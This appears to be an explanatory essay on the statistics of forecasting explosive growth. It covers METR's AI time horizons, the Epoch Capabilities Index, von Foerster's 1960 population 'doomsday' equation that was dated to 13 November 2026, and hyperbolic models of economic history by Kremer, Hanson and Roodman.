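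Their model also shows that a downward bend on the logarithmic plot does not have to lead to a ceiling. Growth can instead slow from one exponential rate to a lower one, which is how the record of computing looks if the lower estimates of its recent growth are right.

Estimates of a ceiling improve once growth has clearly passed its inflection point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* follows the second wave of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in Toronto and its surrounding area in 2003. An S-curve fitted to cases up to 25 May gave a ceiling of 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four more days of data raised the estimate to 271. By 6 June it had settled at just under 249, still outside the original range. The inflection point fell on 24 May, but it could be identified from the fits only a week later.

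Chance also limits how precisely an outbreak's size can be forecast, even when the rates of infection and recovery are known exactly. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* shows that, for outbreaks bound to die out, the standard deviation of the final size is larger than its average unless people stop being infectious at more than about 2.4 times the rate at which they infect others.

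### How soon an observer could detect acceleration

Li and colleagues work out whether data can reveal accelerating growth before the predicted explosion, using a version of their AI research model that has no deployment delay. In this version, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies software quality by the same factor. The average wait for the next improvement gets shorter after each one if research is accelerating, but stays the same if growth is exponential.

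The times below assume the easiest case for the observer, who sees every improvement when it arrives, knows the original average wait, and knows exactly how much each improvement would shorten the next wait if research were accelerating. Any acceleration starts at the beginning of the record. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer decides once whether research is accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The times also assume that software quality initially grows at a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

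| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

With 1% improvements, most of the time to the explosion is still ahead when the observer can decide which type of growth the data show. With doublings, on average less than a tenth of that time remains, and the 90% range for the time left is 0.85 to 2.8 months.

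Small improvements make acceleration easier to spot because there are many of them. A single wait between improvements may be short by luck, but luck averages out over a hundred waits. The evidence also builds up quickly, because each wait reflects the accelerations from all the earlier improvements. Li and colleagues prove that the number of improvements needed to detect acceleration rises only slowly as the improvements get smaller. When the acceleration per improvement is small, halving it requires only about 1.6 times as many improvements.

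A real observer is much worse off. No fixed number of observations guarantees detection if the acceleration per improvement can be arbitrarily small. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that an observer who doesn't know the original average wait would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. People outside an AI company see occasional model releases, each of which combines many improvements, so their position is probably closer to the lower rows of the table than to the first.

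Even an observer who knows that an explosion is coming can't date it precisely. In the version with doublings, the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. These multiples stay the same as the explosion approaches, so the uncertainty shrinks in months but not as a share of the time left.

### The shape depends on the measure

All these tests assume that the numbers on the vertical axis measure the right thing on the right scale. A population has a natural unit, one person, but ability doesn't. This matters in chess, where players' Elo ratings are calculated from the results of games. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much against them, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent of fixed strength and gains 50 rating points a year.

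| Year | Lead in Elo points | Ratio of expected scores | Program's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating grows linearly, the ratio grows exponentially, and the share of points follows the upper half of a logistic curve. All three describe the same program playing the same games, so it makes no sense to ask whether its chess ability "really" grows exponentially.

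A change of scale can even create a singularity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI agents by their time horizon. It gives them tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a curve for an agent's chance of success against that human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to do a two-hour task.

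Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing per hour of human work in a task. Its horizon is then ln 2 divided by that failure rate. At 10% an hour, the horizon is 6.9 hours. If the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year, the horizon after t years is

0.693/(0.10 − 0.01t) hours,

which is a hyperbola. The horizon is 14 hours in year 5, 69 hours in year 9 and infinite in year 10. Yet the agent only becomes perfectly reliable on these tasks, at a steady pace, and nothing about its speed or intelligence becomes infinite. Real agents may never reach a failure rate of zero, but a horizon whose doubling times keep shrinking could still reflect steady gains in reliability. Some dated forecasts rest on such shrinking doublings.

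Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that claims of exponential AI progress need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. He argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. This undermines claims about the shape of progress in general. It is a much weaker objection to a threshold claim about a stated measure, such as the date on which a horizon passes one month, because that date is the same on any scale.

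Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a distortion of this kind in METR's data. He recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI systems improved steadily in Fithian's units of difficulty, their horizons on a logarithmic plot would rise faster through that range and then slow down.

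### The trend in METR's time horizons

METR tested several curves on the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and adds that fitting the early part of a logistic curve can produce very different ceilings from slightly different data.

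Since then the doubling time appears to have fallen. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at about 210 days over the longer record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) gives 165 days with its original tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives about 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158) with a newer set of tasks and more recent models.

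METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of roughly 110 days and a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A single exponential from 2019 to 2026 would have a constant doubling time, so a growth rate that has risen fits these figures better. The doubling time fell by 50 days, from 185 to 135, and then by 25, to 110. This looks more like levelling off than the straight-line fall to zero expected of a hyperbola. But the figures cover overlapping periods and different sets of tasks, so they can't establish which kind of growth occurred. An exponential that became steeper around 2024 would describe them about as well as a gradual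 acceleration.

The time horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. In March 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few tasks were still hard enough to test the model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human completion times for many of the longest tasks were only estimates. The ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every 129 days, which is enough uncertainty to easily hide a bend in the curve.

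ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human completion times affect the trend. Plausible errors could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error by the same factor in every horizon moves the line on a logarithmic plot up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the factor grew with task length. This could happen if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether they were.

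The tasks also differ from much of what researchers do. METR's main results come from tasks that a computer can score. The November update added work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

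*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap stayed constant and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a threshold would be reached only about 18 or 19 months later than forecast. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply, which is a more serious problem. Four months is a short record, but if the difference persists, the benchmark trend gives the wrong doubling time for real research work, and the error grows with every doubling.

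### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Analysts interpret these scores by their differences, as with Elo ratings, so they look for a straight line on a linear axis. If progress accelerates, the line becomes steeper.

In November 2026 METR reported on progress at Anthropic, using an internal version of the index. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), capabilities advanced about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The uncertainty is wide, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, measured from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's public report omits most of the evidence that the investigators found most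 informative.

Other lines fit the published points too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's scores jumped once when it introduced its larger Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's assessment counts against a jump alone, but a jump followed by the steeper slope fits the points quite well. The estimated speedup therefore depends on whether the analyst allows for a jump, and a year of data from one company contains too few models to show whether there was one.

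METR's horizons and Anthropic's index scores both suggest that progress has sped up. Neither shows that it will keep speeding up, which would require the slope to rise again. Even if the slope doubled every year, the index would grow only exponentially, without a singularity.

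## Comparing a dated forecast with its outcome: world population and 13 November 2026

One well-known singularity date has already passed. In the *Science* paper *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a growth equation to two thousand years of population estimates. In the equation, the population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The equation matched the actual population fairly well for more than thirty years. On that day, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to the UN figure that DeGeurin (2026) cites in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

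### A growth rate that rises with population

Earlier forecasters had often assumed that human population follows a logistic curve. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, the biologist Raymond Pearl and others predicted one ceiling after another, and the population passed each one without levelling off. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his two colleagues assumed no ceiling.

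They accepted that crowding slows growth among creatures that compete for food, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people can act together against nature because they communicate, and a larger group may do this better. In *News just in*, Hart (2026) contrasts people with bacteria in a dish, which multiply exponentially under ideal conditions but can't think of ways to improve those conditions.

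Von Foerster and colleagues therefore let the growth rate rise with the population x:

x'/x = k·x^(1/α).

This is the power-law equation x' = kx^p with p = 1 + 1/α, so its solution is the hyperbolic formula C/(t* − t)^α.

The growth rate here is births minus deaths per person, which the paper treats as a rough reflection of living standards. In its model, more people bring better living conditions, and better conditions bring still more people. (The economist Michael Kremer later built a growth model on a related idea.) The first of these effects has held up well, since food production has mostly kept pace with the population. The forecast failed because better living conditions did not keep raising the growth rate.

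### Two thousand years on one curve

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and chose the constants that gave the smallest total squared error. The result was

population = 1.79×10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The curve typically missed the data by about 7%. The fitted α of 0.990 ± 0.009 makes the growth exponent about 2.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. On this curve, the growth rate at any time is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026, which gives 1.5% a year in 1960 and 10% a year in late 2016. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

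The exact day was a joke, since the decimal .87 falls in the middle of November and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, points out that the original paper gives the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years. That is about 2,000 days either way, so the range runs from 2021 to 2032.

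The authors took the range seriously, though. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it to within about ten years, because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation.

The 4% is a share of calendar time, and it makes the extrapolation look much safer than it was. Measured in doublings, the forecast covered a longer span than the data. On the fitted curve, the population doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, then six more times by November 2025, and infinitely many times in the year after that.

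The equation was also bound to fail before its date because there is a limit to how fast people can reproduce. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the population. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year, and the equation gives a higher rate than that from the end of 2022. The equation also fails for the distant past. The authors noted with amusement that it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

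### A joke, a warning or a forecast?

In the paper's most quoted passage, our great-great-grandchildren do not starve but "will be squeezed to death". Its formula still gives each person about two square metres of land on 12 November 2026, the day before the predicted date. To prevent this, the paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. The paper listed suggestions such as legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, and expected any such mechanism to be extraordinarily hard to set up.

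People still disagree about how seriously to take the forecast. The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed it in *Science* in the autumn of 2026, in *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits Birchenall with recovering the modelling innovation, early successes and eventual failure of von Foerster's paper, but objects that he missed its tongue-in-cheek character. Rocha knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that a system that adapts cannot be predicted from past data, and that humanity should limit its own growth before scarce resources did. In 1960, by contrast, Time magazine had presented von Foerster as the latest person to predict human extinction, and called his equations "earnest and scholarly".

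Rocha is surely right about the infinity, but the claim about accuracy is still open to criticism, even though the exact day was a joke. The authors also wrote that they expected "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations. Even as a warning, the paper depends on the curve continuing for several decades if nobody intervenes, and the growth rate began to fall within ten years.

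### Objections and early checks

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961. The demographer Ansley Coale was among those who responded. The authors replied in April 1962 with the article *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby includes the whole exchange in his list *Papers on World Population*.

Demographers distinguish a projection, which is a calculation of what would follow from stated assumptions, from a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen. The 1960 paper contains both. Its subtitle is a projection, because it predicts an infinite population only "if" the population grows as it has for two millennia. The promise to date doomsday to within ten years is a forecast, because it is made without that condition.

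In 1990 Umpleby compared the dispute to a scientific revolution. He said demographers assumed that population would be stable, whereas natural scientists observed that it was unstable. For a long time, the figures seemed to support the natural scientists. In 1975, when the mathematician James Serrin published *Is Doomsday on Target?* in *Science*, the population was about 4.1 billion, half a billion more than the formula gives. Umpleby titled his 1987 note *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that the population was still above the formula's figure in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

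### When the formula and the population parted

The table sets the formula against UN estimates. The last two columns give the average growth rate since the previous row.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
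| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 8.9% | 1.2% |

The totals crossed around 1993, when the historian Alan MacEachern, another of Gibbs's interviewees, says the formula began to falter. In *Population Equation*, Dahl (2005) put the population at about 6.5 billion in September 2005, when the formula gave 8.7 billion.

The actual growth rate fell below the formula's rate much earlier than the population fell below the formula's prediction. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula's rate in 1968 was only 1.7%, so the population was growing faster than predicted. From the mid-1970s the formula's rate was higher than the actual rate, but the population's earlier lead took almost twenty years to disappear. In 1987, when Umpleby's note reported that the population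 was still above the prediction, the formula's rate was 2.5% a year and the actual rate was about 1.8%.

The formula's good record up to 1990 was therefore partly luck. Growth was first faster than predicted and then slower, and the errors offset each other in the population total. A plot of the growth rate against population would have shown the problem by about 1980, because the growth rate had begun to fall while the formula predicted that it would rise.

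A plain exponential would have been more accurate. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, calculated that the world population, then passing 4 billion, would reach about 15 billion by 2050 if it kept growing at the same rate. That implies about 9.8 billion people in late 2026, which is 18% too many.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The UN estimates that women had an average of about five children in the early 1960s and now have little more than two. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis finding that humanity has probably fallen below replacement fertility for the first time. This is the number of children per woman, slightly above two, at which each generation just replaces itself. The population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls below this level because past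 growth has left so many people of childbearing age.

Cohen concluded that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, but the paper does discuss smaller families, as something governments would have to bring about with great difficulty. Average family size has since fallen to about the level that the peoplo-stat was supposed to enforce. China did use compulsion, but in most countries birth rates fell without it, and they often fell furthest where living standards were highest. Better conditions no longer led to more people, so the second half of the feedback loop no longer held.

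Growth since then looks more like a logistic curve than a hyperbola. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) dates the change to about 1966 and finds that the growth rate has since fallen roughly in a straight line as the population has risen. The growth rate was 2.1% in 1968 and half that about fifty years later, and a straight line through those two points, plotted against population, reaches zero at around 12 billion people. This is well above the peak of about 10.3 billion in the UN's 2024 projection, so even a curve that fits the last sixty years does not reliably predict where growth will stop.

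### Yakovenko's later hyperbola

With data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, Yakovenko found that no single curve covers the whole record. Growth was exponential until about 3000 BCE, with a doubling time of roughly 1,900 years. After that, the growth rate began to rise noticeably with the population x, as in the equation

x'/x = 1/T + x/C,

where T and C are constants. While x is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. Once x is large, the second term dominates and growth is hyperbolic with p = 2.

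The constants that fit the population data up to 1700 give a singularity in 3130. From around 1700, a population of a given size grew four times as much each year as before, and the constants that fit this faster growth give a singularity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels.

If he is right, someone in 1700 with perfect data and this equation would have predicted a date 1,100 years later than the one that fits the next three centuries. That casts doubt on the idea that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years. It also means that no one could have foreseen the change in the constants from the equation's close fit over more than eleven thousand years.

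Yakovenko argues that world population grew hyperbolically from 1700 to 2000, because its reciprocal falls in nearly a straight line, and that it left the hyperbola after 2000. But with his constants, the hyperbola gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, more than a third above the actual figure, which suggests that the population left it earlier. The error is hard to see on his chart because the reciprocal of a large number is close to zero. On a vertical axis tall enough to show the reciprocal for 1700, the gap of more than two billion people in 2000 takes up less than 3% of the height.

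He avoids the infinity by replacing the time left, t* − t, with

√((t* − t)² + 32²),

which never falls below 32 years. The population then peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and declines as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062.

The world's population has already passed that peak. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's and gave 8.062 billion for 2023. The population is growing by about 70 million a year, so even that series would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. A peak in 2030 is also very unlikely. The world has about 130 million births a year and just over 60 million deaths, so for growth to stop, births would have to halve or deaths double within four years.

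The data don't support the decline either. The formula is symmetrical about 2030, so it produces a steep fall regardless of birth and death rates. Yakovenko suggests that hyperbolic growth had to end because the population can't change much faster than a human lifetime allows. Something like this must be true, but a limit on the growth rate doesn't imply a peak. In his formula the growth rate never exceeds about 1.6% a year, and a population growing at a constant 1.6% would stay within that limit without ever peaking.

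The UN's 2024 projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s, and *Population decline*, a review from the same year, projects about 10 billion people at the peak. Yakovenko replies that the UN keeps moving its date closer to the present, and that a peak in 2030 is roughly compatible with some low scenarios. The peak may well come before the 2080s. But he also argues that a delay of a decade or two would not affect his main findings. Such a delay would remove most of the difference between his forecast and the UN's.

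Another recent model failed in a similar way. *Footprints to singularity*, published in 2021, combined faster-than-exponential growth with limits on the planet's resources. Its 80% confidence range for the 2020 population was 7.0 to 7.5 billion, and it predicted a peak of 7.2 to 7.6 billion between 2018 and 2023. The UN estimates that the population was 7.9 billion in 2020, and by 2023 it was above 8 billion and still rising.

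### What the error of ±5.5 years left out

The error that von Foerster and colleagues gave for their date is a formal error. It measures how far the fitted date could shift because the 24 estimates scatter around the curve. The calculation assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct until that date, so it does not allow for a fall in fertility or any other change in how populations grow.

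With the 1960 constants held fixed, each later population implies a singularity date. The 1975 population gives 2021, the 1990 population gives 2025, and the 2000 population gives 2030. All three dates are inside the published range or within a few months of it. But the 2010 population gives 2036, the 2020 population gives 2043, and the November 2026 population of 8.3 billion gives 2049. Since 2010, the implied date has moved later by about nine months a year.

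More data of the same kind would have reduced the formal error without making the date more reliable. All 24 estimates came from a world in which most families were large, and a thousand more from the same centuries would have provided just as little evidence about a world with small families. The small misfit of 7% showed that population had followed the curve but not why, and the forecast depended on the reason continuing to apply.

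Evidence of why the forecast failed was available in 1960, but not in the series that von Foerster and colleagues fitted. Birth rates in much of Western Europe had fallen a long way over the previous century while living standards rose, which contradicted the assumption that better conditions lead to faster population growth. Von Foerster and colleagues had chosen world totals partly to keep migration and local fluctuations from distorting the curve, but those totals also hid the countries where the feedback between living conditions and population growth had already weakened.

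## Recognising the gradual start of explosive growth

The 1960 population formula failed because the growth rate stopped rising. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a growth rate can look constant for a century even though the equation behind it leads to a singularity.

An equation that mixes exponential and hyperbolic growth behaves like this:

x' = ax + bx².

In Yakovenko's equation for world population x, the growth rate is a + bx. Suppose x starts at 1, a is 2% a year and b is one hundredth of a. The bx term then adds only 0.02 percentage points to the initial growth rate.

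A substitution like the one for the logistic equation solves it. Let y = x/(x + 100). Working out the slope of y gives y' = 0.02y, so y grows exponentially from 1/101. When y reaches 1, x is infinite, which happens at

t* = ln(101)/0.02 ≈ 231 years.

| Year | Size | Growth rate | Exponential at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.02% | 1 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 2.06% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 2.16% | 7.4 |
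| 150 | 25 | 2.5% | 20 |
| 196 | 100 | 4% | 50 |
| 220 | 417 | 10% | 81 |
| 230 | 6,560 | 133% | 99 |

The growth rate takes 196 years to double, and the singularity follows 35 years later. When the growth rate reaches m times a, the singularity is ln(m/(m − 1))/a years away. That leaves 120 years when growth is 2.2% a year, 80 years at 2.5%, and only 11 years at 10%.

Nobody could recognise this growth as explosive from its first hundred years. If the second term were negative, the equation would be logistic, with a ceiling of 100. In year 100 the growth rate would be 1.86% under the logistic equation, 2% under a pure exponential and 2.16% under the explosive equation. If an economy's booms and recessions typically moved a year's growth by 1.5 percentage points, an observer would need more than 300 years of figures to tell an average of 2.16% from one of 2%.

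### Why more people might mean faster growth

Economic history is the main reason to suspect that growth contains a term like bx². Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. With N for population, A for the level of technology and g for research productivity per person,

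A'/A = gN.

Kremer then assumes, as Malthus did, that population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. Output on a fixed amount of land is A·N^α, with α below 1 because extra workers add less and less. Income per person is therefore A·N^(α−1). For this to stay at subsistence, A must grow at 1 − α times the growth rate of N, which gives

N'/N = gN/(1 − α).

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, so the growth exponent p is 2.

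He tested this on estimates going back to one million BC. Across 37 periods, the growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. When he estimated the exponent p from the data, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4. He also compared regions that had no contact with each other before 1500. Those with more land, and so more people at the outset, had faster growth in technology and population. This comparison is valuable because it doesn't depend on a single world series, although few such regions existed.

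Kremer didn't expect the pattern to last. In a fuller version of his model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so income gradually rises above subsistence. If richer people have fewer children, population growth eventually falls. He gave this as the reason growth in the 1970s and 1980s was below his line.

### A sequence of exponentials

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes much the same history with a sum of four exponentials instead of a hyperbola. Hanson used estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back two million years. The sum differed from the 54 data points by 1.8% on average, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004.

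Hanson's preferred version has three modes of growth. World product doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. The comparison with the hyperbola gives Hanson's models some advantage, because each has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has only two or three.

A sum of exponentials has no singularity, but it can also accelerate after a long period of slow growth. Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1% of an economy and grows at 30% a year, while everything else grows at 2%.

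| Year | New sector's share | Growth rate of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 6% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 21% | 8% |
| 25 | 52% | 17% |
| 30 | 82% | 25% |
| 40 | 99% | 30% |

Neither sector's growth rate ever changes. The total accelerates only because the faster sector becomes a larger part of it.

Hanson calculated that if the next growth mode sped growth up by as much as earlier transitions had, world product would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later version of the abstract, Hanson wrote of "days, not years". With so few past transitions, these figures are closer to an illustration than an estimate. The same method predicted the timing badly. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

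### Roodman's distribution of dates

History contains plagues, wars and lucky inventions, which a smooth curve leaves out. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds them in. Roughly, his equation for world product y is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks,

where s and B set how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy, and δ is a constant drift. Each run of the model gives a different history, so the result is a range of explosion dates. From data since 10,000 BC he estimates B at 0.55, which means a growth exponent of 1.55. The median date of the explosion is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Other choices of data move the median to between 2041 and 2060. The chance that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10^69.

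That tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and recent growth is evidence against the model. Since 1960, world product has fallen lower and lower in the range the model predicts. The median predicted date for the explosion has also moved later. As part of a check on his data, Roodman fitted the model to figures ending in 2000 and got a median of 2031. With figures up to 2019, the median was 2047. The predicted explosion was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

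The formula for t*, which leaves out the shocks and the drift, points to the same problem. With an exponent of 1.55 and an explosion in 2047, it implies growth of about 9% a year by late 2026, about three times the actual rate.

Other work finds similar exponents. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts p between 1.5 and 1.75, and calculates that an economy growing at 1% a year would reach infinity in about 200 years. In *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) fit world output with a hyperbola corresponding to p = 1.5. They attribute such growth to the recombination of existing ideas, and stress that their model has no singularity when it advances in discrete steps. Their output figures and Roodman's both derive from the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

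Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as explode. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources. Output accelerates as before, then falls to zero after the resources run out.

### How much the early figures can show

All these fits depend on population estimates for times before anyone counted the world's people. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined archaeological data and found almost no evidence that growth followed a hyperbola before the Industrial Revolution. In his view, a single change from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola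 does.

The early acceleration of population growth in Kremer's table depends on the estimate for AD 1. The table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth averaged 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.061% in the second. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1, the averages become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed. Roodman uses an error range of 75% in either direction for the AD 1 figure.

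A commenter under Garfinkel's post accepts that these centuries provide very little evidence, but still favours continuous acceleration. He argues that a series of separate exponentials needs more constants and fits poorly after 1500, when the data are much better. Both are reasonable points, but a single transition lasting several centuries would also produce a rising growth rate after 1500. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open the choice between continuous acceleration and a new mode of growth, and the data don't justify a firmer conclusion.

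If growth always rises with the size of the economy, forecasters should expect a further acceleration, but if the Industrial Revolution was a single event, another acceleration would need a new cause.

### What stopped around 1960

The most common explanation for the interruption is the fall in birth rates. Once richer families began to have fewer children, extra output went into higher incomes instead of into more people with more ideas. Machines made up for the missing labour, since one tractor can do the work of many farmhands, but they didn't come up with new ideas. The economy kept growing, but without the feedback from output to population to ideas that had made its growth accelerate.

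In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, Davidson (2021) argues that this explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. It would also explain why the singularity dates predicted by fitted hyperbolas keep moving later.

Steady growth remains harder to explain than acceleration. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. If new ideas depended only on the number of Americans, income growth should have slowed. Ideas from other countries and a growing share of people working in research may have made up the difference. But Roodman is right that it would be a coincidence for such forces to offset each other for two centuries, and that standard models produce steady growth largely by assuming it.

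### How automation could restart the feedback

If the loop broke because extra output no longer led to more inventors, AI could restore it. A company can't buy a larger population, but it can buy more computers. If these do research as well as people, extra output again leads to more ideas.

A model that Sandberg describes shows when this is enough. Let K be capital, meaning machines and buildings, and L the number of workers. Leaving out constant factors,

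K' = K^α·(AL)^(1−α),

A' = K^β·L^γ·A^θ.

In the first equation, people invest a fixed share of output. In the second, new technology comes from capital, workers and existing technology, and the exponents β, γ and θ measure how much each contributes. If the number of workers is fixed, we can find the boundary by letting capital grow in proportion to technology, so that A can replace K. Then A' is proportional to A^(β+θ), and the model has a singularity if β + θ is above 1.

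If machines do the researchers' work, capital replaces L in the second equation and the exponent becomes β + γ + θ. With β = 0.2, γ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6, the exponent rises from 0.8 to 1.2. Growth that was slowing down now reaches a singularity in finite time, even though ideas are no easier to find.

If machines instead do all the work of ordinary production, including making more machines, capital grows at a rate proportional to the level of technology, A. If technology still improves by 2% a year, the growth rate of capital also rises by 2% a year. It would take 35 years to go from 3% to 6%, and another 35 to reach 12%. This is double-exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), between growth rates that rise without limit and output that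 becomes infinite on a particular date. Output can become infinite on a particular date only if the extra output also speeds up research enough.

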